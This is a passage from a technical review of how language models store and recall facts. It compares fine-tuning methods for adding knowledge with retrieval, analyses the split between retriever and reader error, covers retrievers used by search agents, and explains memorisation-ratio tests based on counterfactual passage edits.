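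They say that a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in something like its original context. The model gets the Wikipedia article up to the point just before the answer, and passes if it can either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They say that a model knows a fact if it can answer four questions without the article. Two go in the same direction as the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model answers each question eight times, and more than half of the gradable responses have to be right.

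The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. This share fell to 11–12% when they reasoned first.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since one success out of two is easier than four out of four. Comparing rare and popular facts is more convincing because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. So these models have mostly stored the rare facts in this set, but often can't produce them on request.

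Making a model larger helped more with storing facts than with recalling them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, failures to recall stored facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Because these are single facts that need no chain of deduction, Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has already stored. But thinking also makes answers slower and more expensive, which removes some of the speed advantage over a search.

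The result applies to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, whereas Li tested much more obscure facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Li doesn't separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall, so some of those failures may be failures of recall. Still, Calderon and colleagues' figures don't show that large models have stored nearly everything, especially when the facts are in private documents or are newer than the model.

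### Adding facts after pretraining

To put a new fact in the weights of a finished model, the developer has to train it further. The obvious method, continuing to train on the new documents, works badly. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleWikiQA, which asks for obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings.

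| What the 8-billion-parameter model received | SimpleWikiQA, % correct | FinanceBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Training on the documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Training with Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No training, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

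In Active Reading, a model first suggests ways to study a particular document, such as putting the events on a timeline or linking them to related facts. It then uses each suggestion to write new training text. In the version shown here, the model is also given the kind of test to prepare for. Each training method used about 4 billion words.

The last row shows what this model could do with a perfect retriever. Active Reading matches it on Wikipedia trivia but falls far short on the financial questions, many of which require reasoning about the figures as well as finding them. A better reader can answer more questions from the same documents, so the last row isn't a ceiling for retrieval in general. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.6% of SimpleWikiQA questions correctly with the right document in the prompt.

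The documents behind SimpleWikiQA make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles to the training set, accuracy dropped substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied the method to all 6 million articles, generating 1 trillion tokens, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions. Li's link between size and knowledge therefore describes models with ordinary training. A developer who cares about one body of facts can do much better, but it takes a lot of training. Llama 3's developers used about 15 trillion tokens for their whole model, so Lin and colleagues generated about a fifteenth as many for a single encyclopedia.

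*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning studies from 2024 found retrieval hard to surpass. They found this even though a real retriever sometimes fetches the wrong passage, which should make it easier to beat than a perfect one. One method, EntiGraph, came fairly close. It has a language model list the people, places and things in a document and then write about how they are related. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes using it to turn 1.3 million tokens of text into 455 million. Training on the larger text gave 80% of the improvement that a model gets from having the documents available when it answers.

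Han, Kim and colleagues compared four such methods, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about 265 long texts. They generated up to 700 million tokens to train Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy levelled off for all four methods, at least 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms. Mixing generated questions and answers with generated documents raised accuracy to 67.0%, a relative 2.6% above retrieval, which implies that retrieval scored about 65.3%. Generating each document around a particular question increased the lead to 4.4%, or about 3 percentage points.

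They think the mixture works because the model learns the facts from the documents and learns how to recall them from the questions. To test this, they combined documents about the QuALITY texts with questions about medical records, which contain none of the same facts. This mixture still worked better than the documents alone, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that recall is a separate problem from storage.

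Across two models and three document collections, the trained model beat retrieval in five of six cases, by 2.6% on average. Using both gave the best results. The extra training raised the scores of models with retrieval by 9.1%.

Storing facts this way still requires a lot of generated text, particularly for small models. Han, Kim and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as many generated tokens as there are in the original documents, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as many. The amount of rewriting matters for other methods too. *SPA* (2026) reports that the SEAL method reached only 58.2% with 5 rewrites per passage and improved with 27. Newer methods may need less generated text. In *DKL* (2026), increasing the generated data from half the standard amount to four times the standard amount improved the method's accuracy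 with retrieval by only 2.24%, while a competing method, PA-RAG, gained more than 10%. *DKL* also beat its competitors closed-book.

Training facts into a finished model can also damage its other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters until they had memorised up to 50,000 invented facts. The models' scores fell on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Small models lost the most, but larger ones also declined beyond 10,000 facts. Models trained to query a database instead kept their scores almost unchanged, and they learned to do so in fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts. Mixing in ordinary text may prevent some of this damage, since it restored general performance in Lin and colleagues' model.

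### Turning retrieved evidence into a memory

Some researchers leave the language model alone and train a separate memory module beside it. ResMem, from Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, uses a retriever to train the module and then no longer needs it. The language model, Mistral 7B, stays frozen throughout. Training goes as follows:

1. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, BM25 finds related passages.
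2. The language model reads those passages followed by the text. At every position, the developer saves its 64 most probable next tokens and their probabilities. These are the targets.
3. The same model reads the text again without the passages, which gives its unaided scores for the next token.
4. The memory module, with about 1.5 billion parameters, takes the model's internal state and outputs a correction to each score.
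5. Training adjusts the module so that the unaided scores plus the correction match the targets. It also rewards predicting the token that actually came next.

When the system answers a question, it adds the correction to the model's scores without searching for anything. A setting γ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the correction counts. If the module has learned its targets perfectly, the final probability of each token is proportional to

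(unaided probability)^(1−γ) · (target probability)^γ

Suppose the unaided model gives "Starmer" a probability of 0.6 and "Burnham" 0.2, while the target probabilities from an up-to-date Wikipedia are 0.05 and 0.9. With γ = 0.3, the ratio of "Burnham" to "Starmer" is (0.2/0.6)^0.7 × (0.9/0.05)^0.3 = 1.10, so the system answers "Burnham". With γ = 0.2, the ratio is 0.74 and the answer is still "Starmer". A low γ protects the model's confident answers, whether they are correct or out of date. If the prime minister changes again, the developer has to retrain the module.

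Two earlier systems, MLP Memory and Memory Decoder, train their modules to imitate a nearest-neighbour search. Such a search stores a vector for every position in the corpus and the token that followed it. Given new text, it finds the most similar positions and predicts the tokens that followed them. The module learns these predictions separately from the language model, and the system averages the two sets of probabilities only when it answers a question.

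This can go wrong because the search tends to be overconfident. It puts at least 95% of the probability on a single token at 87% of positions, while the model reading evidence does so at 24%. A module that learns this overconfidence can easily override a correct answer. On 38,627 test questions, MLP Memory corrected 633 of Mistral's wrong answers and made 482 right ones wrong. ResMem corrected 704 and made 381 wrong, while Memory Decoder corrected 124 and made 138 wrong.

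The stored vectors also take up a lot of space. For about one sixty-fourth of Wikipedia, preparing the nearest-neighbour targets required 602 GiB of files, compared with 32 GiB for ResMem. These files are needed only to build the memory. The finished module takes up about 2.9 GiB of graphics memory at 16-bit precision. A BM25 index for all of English Wikipedia takes up 16.7 GB, but it can be stored on an ordinary disk.

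The next table gives the mean F1 over five question sets. The means in the four middle rows are averages of the published scores for each set.

| System | Mean F1, % |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B alone | 32.83 |
| With BM25 retrieval | 29.55 |
| With Memory Decoder | 33.20 |
| With LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 33.59 |
| With MLP Memory | 33.72 |
| With ResMem | 34.48 |

ResMem improves on Mistral by 1.65 points, a small gain for a module a fifth of the model's size. It also beats BM25 retrieval by almost 5 points, but that baseline is surprisingly weak, since Mistral scored lower with retrieved passages than without them. Most of the drop came from WebQuestions, where F1 fell from 30.8% to 16.8%. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, retrieval raised Mistral's score to about the same level as ResMem's.

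Answer length may explain some of this. The version with retrieval could write up to 64 tokens and the others only 12, and extra words lower F1. The passages made the correct answers more probable on the three general question sets, including WebQuestions, so they evidently contained useful information. ResMem's exact match on Natural Questions was 19.0%, while Atlas-XL scored 58.8% with its trained retriever. Atlas-XL had also trained on such questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, but it does show that a 29.55% baseline is a poor guide to what a good retrieval system can do.

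### The case for memorising

A reader that answers from its weights doesn't have to wait for a search or process several pages of text. ResMem adds 8.6% to Mistral's response time when it handles 16 questions at once, and 16.3% for a single question. Houliston and colleagues, who argue for lookups, acknowledge that memorising reduces the work per answer, because the model writes no query and makes no external call. If the facts are stable and many people ask about them, the savings could eventually cover the cost of training. The system also needs no index, which is useful on a device without a connection.

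Calderon and colleagues add that a model needs stored knowledge to write fluently and to connect facts from different contexts. This is plausible and fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models read passages better when the answers had appeared in their pretraining data. Some developers nevertheless pretrain models to leave facts outside the weights.

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Das and colleagues found that a model can learn to answer questions about facts it has memorised by rote, despite the common objection that it can only repeat the memorised sentences. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model memorise invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", with 100 pairs for each of five relations. They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about half of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" With one training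 phrasing per relation, accuracy on phrasings the model hadn't seen rose from 36% to 76%. The model could also answer questions about pairs it had only learned by rote, and questions in languages other than English.

The second stage worked better when the model had learned the pairs more thoroughly. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten phrasings reached about the same accuracy as the two-stage method, roughly 90%, but needed twice as many training tokens. A little training on how to use memorised facts can make many of them accessible, much as the generated questions did for Han, Kim and colleagues.

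The model still used memorised facts less accurately than facts in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked it to reverse the mother relation, it got 26% right, even after training on reversed versions of some of the pairs. With the original fact in the prompt, it got all of them right. On questions that required combining two facts, it got 36% right from memory and 95% with both facts in the prompt.

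## How much accuracy a better retriever adds

A better retriever helps only with questions that the reader gets wrong for lack of the right passage, because the reader can still misread a passage that contains the answer. Basu and colleagues derived a formula that separates these two kinds of error, then trained retrievers and readers of different sizes to see how much each adds to accuracy.

### Splitting the error between the parts

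Let g(x, z) be the reader's average loss on question x with passage z, where the loss is −log p(y | x, z) for the right answer y. The passage with the lowest loss is the best one available for that question. Basu and colleagues compare a trained system with an ideal one, in which the best conceivable reader always gets its best passage. The difference in average loss is the excess risk, and they prove that

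excess risk ≤ generalisation error + retriever error + reader error

The retriever error is the extra loss from not always fetching the best passage:

retriever error = E[Σ_z p(z | x) · g(x, z)] − E[min_z g(x, z)]

Here E means the average over all questions. The reader error is the loss that remains even with the best passage, minus the ideal system's loss, R_ideal (Basu and colleagues call the reader the predictor, so their name for this is predictor error):

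reader error = E[min_z g(x, z)] − R_ideal

They calculate both for the best retriever and reader that the chosen sizes allow. Training on a limited number of questions may not find that pair, and the generalisation error is the resulting shortfall. This error depends on how far the average loss on the training questions can differ from the average over all questions.

In the earlier example, the retriever splits its probability equally between passage A, which names Starmer, and passage B, which is about architecture. Suppose the ideal system is certain of the answer. For the reader that needs the text, which gives the answer a probability of 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B, the retriever error is 1.04 and the reader error is 0.22. For the reader that has memorised the answer (0.9 with A, 0.88 with B), the retriever error is 0.01 and the reader error is 0.11. A low retriever error therefore means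 only that this reader would gain little from a better retriever, since the retriever is equally poor in both cases.

For simple feed-forward networks, Basu and colleagues work out how the bound depends on size. With a retriever of depth L_ret, a reader of depth L_read, n training questions and |Y| possible answers, it has roughly this form, leaving out constants and logarithms:

(L_ret + |Y| · L_read) / √n + L_ret^(−a) + L_read^(−b) + datastore term

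The exponents a and b are positive, so a deeper retriever lowers the retriever error and a deeper reader lowers the reader error, both with diminishing returns. Because the error terms are added together, a deep retriever with a shallow reader can have the same bound as a shallow retriever with a deep reader. But a deeper retriever can't fully replace a deeper reader, because it doesn't reduce the reader error, L_read^(−b). Extra depth also raises the generalisation error unless there are enough extra training questions to offset it. The datastore term shrinks as the datastore grows, if the added text is useful.

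The proof assumes the training questions and the questions users ask later are independent draws from the same distribution. The August update breaks this assumption, because the same question now has a different right answer. Within the theory, memorising "Starmer" is a good way to lower the loss, so the bound doesn't show whether the retriever or the reader should store knowledge when facts change.

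Basu and colleagues also assume that similar passages give the reader similar losses, except for a component that depends only on the question. This is doubtful for facts, because "Starmer heads the government" and "Burnham heads the government" probably have similar vectors but lead to different answers. The analysis covers only one retrieved passage at a time, though they say it extends to several. Because the result is an upper bound, two systems with the same bound can differ in accuracy.

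### Nine combinations of size

Basu and colleagues tested the trade-off by combining three sizes of reader (T5) with three sizes of dense retriever (GTR), using Wikipedia from 2018 as the datastore. The table shows exact match on Natural Questions after they trained the reader and retriever jointly with their expected-loss objective.

| Retriever | Small reader | Base reader | Large reader |
|---|---|---|---|
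| None | 19.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| Small | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Base | 37.8 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| Large | 40.1 | 44.8 | 46.4 |

The smallest pair has only 96 million parameters but beats the large reader without retrieval, 32.8% to 29.1%. Replacing a small retriever with a large one adds 7.3 to 8.2 points, depending on the reader, while replacing a small reader with a large one adds 6.0 to 6.3 points, depending on the retriever. The two gains are almost independent, as one would expect if the errors are additive.

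Enlarging the retriever also adds fewer parameters and slows the system less than enlarging the reader. Replacing the small retriever with the large one adds 300 million parameters, while replacing the small reader with the large one adds 677 million. The difference in speed is much greater. A small reader with a large retriever handles about 800 queries per second and scores 40.1%, while a large reader with a small retriever handles 135 and scores 38.8%. With the small reader, moving from the smallest to the largest retriever reduces speed by less than 3%. When a question arrives, the retriever only has to encode it, whereas the reader has to process the passages and write the answer.

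These speeds exclude the computation needed to prepare the index, which is greater with a larger retriever. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the small reader with the large retriever also scores higher, 56.0% to 52.3%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the exact trade-off between retriever size and reader size may not hold for larger ones.

### Training one part or both

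The advantage of a large retriever depends on training it for the task. Basu and colleagues first trained the reader with an off-the-shelf retriever, then froze the reader and trained the retriever. In a separate run, they trained both together for as many steps as the two stages combined.

| Training, exact match on Natural Questions | Small reader, large retriever | Large reader, small retriever | Both large |
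|---|---|---|---|
| Reader only | 28.3 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Reader, then retriever | 37.9 | 37.2 | 45.0 |
| Both together | 40.1 | 38.8 | 46.4 |

With an untrained retriever, the large reader is the better choice. Training the retriever reverses the order, including on TriviaQA if the retriever and reader are trained together. Developers who can't train their search engine may therefore get more from a better reader than the grid above suggests.

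Joint training beats two-stage training at all nine size combinations on both datasets, but on Natural Questions it adds only 1.4 to 3.4 points. Most of the improvement over training the reader alone comes from training the retriever at all.

This ranking depends on the objective. With perplexity distillation, which trains the retriever to match the reader's preferences among passages, joint training on Natural Questions scores 0.7 to 4.0 points lower than training the retriever around a frozen reader in all nine combinations. This could happen because the reader memorises during joint training, which flattens the retriever's target. But perplexity distillation also has the highest recall of the four objectives on Natural Questions, which counts against that explanation. This evidence is limited because the recall figures don't separate joint training from training with a frozen reader. On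 TriviaQA, joint training is better in six combinations and worse in three.

The recall figures are another hint of memorising. With the large retriever and the expected-loss objective, recall on Natural Questions fell from 60.9% with a small reader to 59.6% with a base-sized one and 58.2% with a large one, while exact match rose from 40.1% to 46.4%. A larger reader probably knows more of the answers already, so it gives the retriever a weaker training signal. But the drop in recall is small and doesn't appear with every objective.

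### Why a less accurate search can be harmless

Developers can make the search noticeably less accurate without affecting the answers, which seems odd if retrieval matters this much. Comparing a question with every passage in a collection of millions is slow, so many systems use approximate search. One common method links each passage vector to its neighbours in a graph, then follows the links towards the question's vector. It examines only part of the collection, so it misses some of the highest-scoring passages.

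Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, deliberately made this search less accurate and gave the retrieved passages to Mistral 7B. They distinguish two kinds of recall, both slightly different from the Recall@k used so far. Search recall is the share of the retriever's true top 10 that the approximate search returns. Document recall is the share of gold passages (those labelled as supporting the answer) that the system returns.

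Cutting search recall from 100% to 70% lowered document recall on Natural Questions only from 27.8% to 24.5%, and answer accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation shows why. Mistral answered 46.7% of the questions correctly closed-book and 84.6% with only gold passages, a gain of about 38 points. Missing another 3.3% of the gold passages should therefore lower accuracy by about 0.033 × 38 = 1.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points. Citation quality fell more, with the share of statements supported by their cited passages dropping from 55.3% to 49.9% as search recall fell from 95% to 70%.

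Changing the retriever had a larger effect. With 10 passages, Mistral scored 56.8% using BGE-base, which stores one vector per passage, and 64.2% using ColBERTv2, which compares the vectors of individual words. Document recall rose by only 4.2 points, from 27.9% to 32.1%. By the same rough calculation, that rise should have added less than 2 points of accuracy, but accuracy rose by 7.4. ColBERTv2 was probably also better at finding useful passages that nobody had labelled.

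Approximate search and a weak retriever therefore cause different kinds of errors. Approximate search leaves the retriever's ranking unchanged but may return the eleventh-ranked result in place of the fourth, while a weak retriever ranks the results wrongly.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, measured how close these substitutes are. They compare the distance from the question to each returned passage with the distance to the passage that an exact search would have put in the same position:

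1/Ratio@k = k / Σ_i (distance to returned passage i / distance to true neighbour i)

A score of 1 means the returned passages are just as close as the true neighbours. On HotpotQA, cutting search recall from 100% to 40% lowered this score only to 0.98, so the substitutes were about 2% further away on average. A language model's grades for the answers stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10. The similarity in wording between the answers and the reference answers also changed little, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, since an answer with the wrong name can be worded almost identically.

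The passages are also partly redundant. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with five gold passages each, Leto and colleagues found that including a single gold passage in the prompt raised accuracy considerably, and that the gains began to level off once about half the gold passages were included. If the reader has memorised the answer, losing a passage may not matter.

*Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that a faster, lower-quality search made answers less accurate. For a Llama reader with 8 billion parameters, exact search gave the best combination of speed and accuracy once the target accuracy was above about 27%. A better search needs fewer passages to reach the same accuracy, so the reader has less text to process, which can save more time than the slower search adds.

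Adding passages can raise recall but lower accuracy. When Leto and colleagues went from 10 ColBERTv2 passages to 100, document recall on Natural Questions rose from 32.1% to 50.6%, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 58.4%. With a single BGE-base passage, Mistral scored 37.9%, below its closed-book accuracy. The prompt restricted the reader to the search results, so an irrelevant passage could make it miss a question that it would have answered correctly without retrieval.

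Recall is also a weak indicator of which passages the reader uses. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each of 10 passages influenced the answer, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a passage to different combinations of the others. Across two retrievers, three readers and three datasets, the retriever's top passage was outside the reader's three most influential passages for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions. The most influential passage was outside the retriever's top three for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions.

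If the two rankings were unrelated, both figures would be 70%. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 ignored the top passage slightly more often than that, while on QAMPARI, where questions have several answers, the figures were between 16% and 41%. The PopQA passages came from Wikipedia pages about the subject of each question, so many of them may have been about equally useful. Randl and colleagues call an ignored top passage "wasted retrieval", but using a different passage may have been the right choice. The rankings agreed more closely when the answer contained a correct label. This doesn't show that agreement causes correct answers, since an easy question helps both the retriever and the reader.

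Zhou and Chen found that retrievers with higher recall generally led to better results in question answering, but not in other tasks. On PubHealth, which asks whether health claims are true, an older dense retriever gave better final results than a state-of-the-art one with higher recall. On Natural Questions, the reader answered 77% of the questions correctly with at least one of the retrievers they tried, but only 43% with the best single retriever. The 77% somewhat overstates the benefit of better retrieval, because several attempts also give the reader several chances to guess. Still, it suggests that much of the missing knowledge was in the datastore but the retriever didn't find it. Training a retriever on the reader's results, as their R3 system does, improved accuracy by 5.2% on average across their tasks.

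### Changing the retriever under a search agent

A search agent can try again when a search fails, so the retriever might matter less. Live web search is a poor way to test this because the results change and outsiders can't swap the search engine's retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents for 830 difficult questions. A typical question gives several indirect clues about an artist, such as a prize, a style of music and the year their country joined the EU. The agent has to combine evidence from about six documents on average.

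They gave each agent either BM25 or the dense retriever Qwen3-Embed-8B, and changed nothing else. Every search returned the beginnings of five documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three open models in a follow-up, *AgentIR*, and added AgentIR-4B, a retriever trained for agents.

| Search agent, % of questions correct | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | AgentIR-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
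| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.3 | 50.2 | 64.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 34.0 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 36.0 | 49.5 | 67.0 |

Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever adds 13 to 22 points for these agents. They also search slightly less often, with GPT-5 going from 23.2 to 21.7 searches per question. The retriever therefore still matters when an agent can search again, although repeated searching compensates for much of BM25's weakness. When BM25 receives the whole question as its query, its top five results include 1.2% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 61.7% of them with the same retriever by writing its own queries.

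Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents directly, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Reading errors therefore explain very little of why it scored only 35.4% with the dense retriever. But the retriever accounts for only part of the 58-point difference, because the agent writes the queries. GPT-5 reached 70.1% with the same retriever and more than twice as many searches. Retriever error and reader error are therefore harder to separate when the reader is an agent.

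Before each search, an agent writes out its reasoning, and AgentIR-4B encodes that reasoning together with the query. In one case, the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" on its own brought up video game studios. In its reasoning, the agent had written that it wanted a Grammy-winning composer and guessed that the style was progressive house. With the reasoning included, AgentIR-4B beat a conventional retriever twice its size by about 15 to 17 points. The guess about progressive house came from the agent's parametric knowledge, so part of the apparent improvement in retrieval depends on facts in the reader's weights.

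A strong agent can also do well with plain word matching. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave GPT-5 a BM25 search tuned for long documents. Each search ranks up to 1,000 documents. The agent first sees five excerpts and can then browse further down the list or open a document. This agent answered 74.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Under the same grading, the earlier GPT-5 agent scored 73.0% with the dense retriever and 58.3% with BM25. With GPT-5.5, the new agent's score rose to 83.1%. Tuning BM25 gave an 18.0% improvement over its default settings.

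This result shows that some of the 14-point difference for GPT-5 came from a badly configured BM25 and a restrictive way of presenting the results. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) also found that BM25 did poorly on whole documents and that its settings affected the outcome. Because Hsu and colleagues changed the agent's tools and time limit as well, their result doesn't show that BM25 is as good as a dense retriever.

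Recall and accuracy are also less closely related for agents. In Hsu and colleagues' system, BM25's rankings contained 90.5% of the evidence documents, but GPT-5 received excerpts from only 62.7%. The earlier agent with the dense retriever received 79.0% and was no more accurate. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, letting an agent open full documents lowered recall but raised accuracy, because the agent searched less and read more of what it found.

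Ranking the whole collection still seems necessary when the collection is large. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares an agent that has BM25 with one that can only search and open raw files, using the same model and 150 questions. On the full collection, the agent with BM25 scored 69.4, 32.5 points more than the raw-file agent. Even BM25 without an agent beat the raw-file agent by 18.0 points on the full collection, though the two were statistically tied on a smaller one. An agent can make up for poor search tools by searching repeatedly, but only while the collection is small enough for those searches to reach the right documents.

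## Telling whether a reader reads or remembers

In the prime minister example, a better retriever and a memorising reader reached the same accuracy, so accuracy can't show whether a reader took an answer from a passage or from its weights. Researchers test this by changing what the reader receives and checking whether its answer changes.

One option is to compare the reader with a closed-book model trained on the same questions. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, did this for Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader that attends to many passages at once. On Natural Questions, the two models gave different answers to 70.9% of the questions, which suggests that the passages had a large effect. But the comparison doesn't show where any single answer came from, because even when the models agree, the reader may have copied from a passage the same answer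 that the closed-book model recalled.

They also counted answers that appeared in none of the retrieved passages, since the reader can't have copied those. Fusion-in-Decoder, with 100 passages per question, produced such an answer for 3.4% of the questions. RAG, with five passages, did so for 20.2%, and for 42.1% when the passages lacked the right answer. These counts miss any remembered answer that also appears in a passage.

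In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) describe a system that wrote paragraph-long answers to questions from Reddit, such as why almost all boats are white, and led the public leaderboard for that task. When they replaced its retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, its score for overlap with reference answers fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges preferred the answers based on retrieved passages 40% of the time and those based on random ones 33% of the time, with 27% ties. When the system chose its words with more randomness, the answers based on random passages came out slightly ahead.

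The overlap score is weak evidence, because an answer that only repeated the question five times scored 20.0, higher than RAG's 16.1. The human votes are more convincing, though the judges found long technical answers hard to assess. Krishna and colleagues also found a likely cause. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the reader could often reuse what it had learned there.

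Testing a reader with random passages doesn't show which source it uses when both the passage and its memory contain an answer. Random passages give the reader nothing useful to copy, so a reader that normally copies might fall back on memory. To find out which source it uses, the passage has to contain a different answer from the one stored in the weights.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

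Longpre and colleagues created such conflicts by editing passages. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the original passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked again. A reader that copies from the passage now answers "Taiwan". If a reader still answers "Germany", the name almost certainly came from its weights, although other details in a passage can sometimes hint at the old answer.

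The full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number.
2. Give the reader the original passage, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
3. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn from the same dataset.
4. Ask again, and count how often the reader gives the old answer, the new answer or something else.

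The memorisation ratio is then

old answers / (old answers + new answers)

Chen and colleagues quote one of the earlier results on Natural Questions as the number of old answers divided by the total of old and new answers. Out of every 100 edited questions, the reader gave the old answer to 17 and the new answer to 47, so the ratio is 17 / (17 + 47) = 0.27, or 27%.

The ratio can mislead because it excludes the other 36 answers. A reader that gave 5 old answers, 5 new ones and 90 others would have a ratio of 50%, even though it rarely recalled the old answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these other answers and found that almost half were made up and didn't appear in the passage. A few were the old answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which don't count as the same answer under exact match.

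A low ratio is also ambiguous. Step 2 checks that the reader can answer with the original passage, but not that the answer is in its weights. A reader that has never stored "Germany" can't produce it from memory, so it gets a low ratio whether it would follow the passage or its memory in a real conflict.

### What raises the ratio

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 readers of four sizes on Natural Questions, giving them one retrieved passage per question. For the test, they bypassed the retriever and supplied the edited passage directly. The ratio rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter reader to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter reader, both on training questions and on test questions whose answers had occurred in the training set. The test doesn't show whether the largest readers had stored more answers or relied on stored answers more often when a passage disagreed.

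One reader's ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on those whose answers hadn't. Most of the old answers therefore seem to come from fine-tuning on questions and answers, the same kind of training that joint systems use.

Longpre and colleagues also trained some readers on passages that the retriever had ranked lower. The less often those passages contained the answer, the higher the memorisation ratio. This fits the earlier account of how a weak retriever leads a reader to memorise. Training on passages that always contained the answer reduced the ratio, and so did adding edited passages to the training set.

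Extractive readers, which can only copy from the passage, had ratios close to zero. But after the edit, they answered at least 15% of the questions they had previously got right with neither the original answer nor the substituted one. An edited passage can therefore confuse even a reader that can't answer from memory.

### Training with many passages

Chen and colleagues objected that practical systems rarely train with a single passage. They trained Fusion-in-Decoder readers of 770 million parameters with different numbers of passages, and used an existing reader trained with 100. To test the readers, they replaced the answer in every retrieved passage. The table gives their results on Natural Questions. Answer recall is recall@k, where k is the number of passages used in training.

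| Reader | Passages in training | Answer recall, % | Memorisation ratio, same number of passages in the test, % | Memorisation ratio, one passage in the test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 1 | 48.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| RAG | 5 | 62.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 20 | 83.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 50 | 86.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
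| Fusion-in-Decoder | 100 | 88.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The ratio falls from 14.1% with one training passage to 3.6% with 100, and most of the drop occurs by five passages. The number of passages at test time has little effect, as the last column shows. A reader trained with 100 passages hardly ever gives the old answer, even when tested with only one.

Answer recall during training probably explains much of this. If the training questions resemble the ones in the table, a single retrieved passage lacks the answer about half the time, so the reader has to memorise or guess. With 100 passages, the answer is missing for only about one question in nine.

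Recall doesn't fully explain this, because RAG had higher recall than the one-passage reader but about the same ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that how a system combines passages also matters. RAG's reader works from one passage at a time, so it often has to answer from an unhelpful one, while Fusion-in-Decoder can take the answer from any of its passages. The comparison is confounded because the two systems use different base models and RAG's five passages contain the answer less often than Fusion-in-Decoder's passages do.

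On TriviaQA, a single retrieved passage contained the answer 67.1% of the time, but the ratio was 34.8%, more than twice as high as on Natural Questions. With 100 passages, the ratio fell to 8.5%. So better recall lowers the ratio within each dataset, but doesn't predict which dataset will have the higher ratio. Even with one passage on Natural Questions, the two studies, which used different versions of the dataset, report ratios of 27% and 14.1%.

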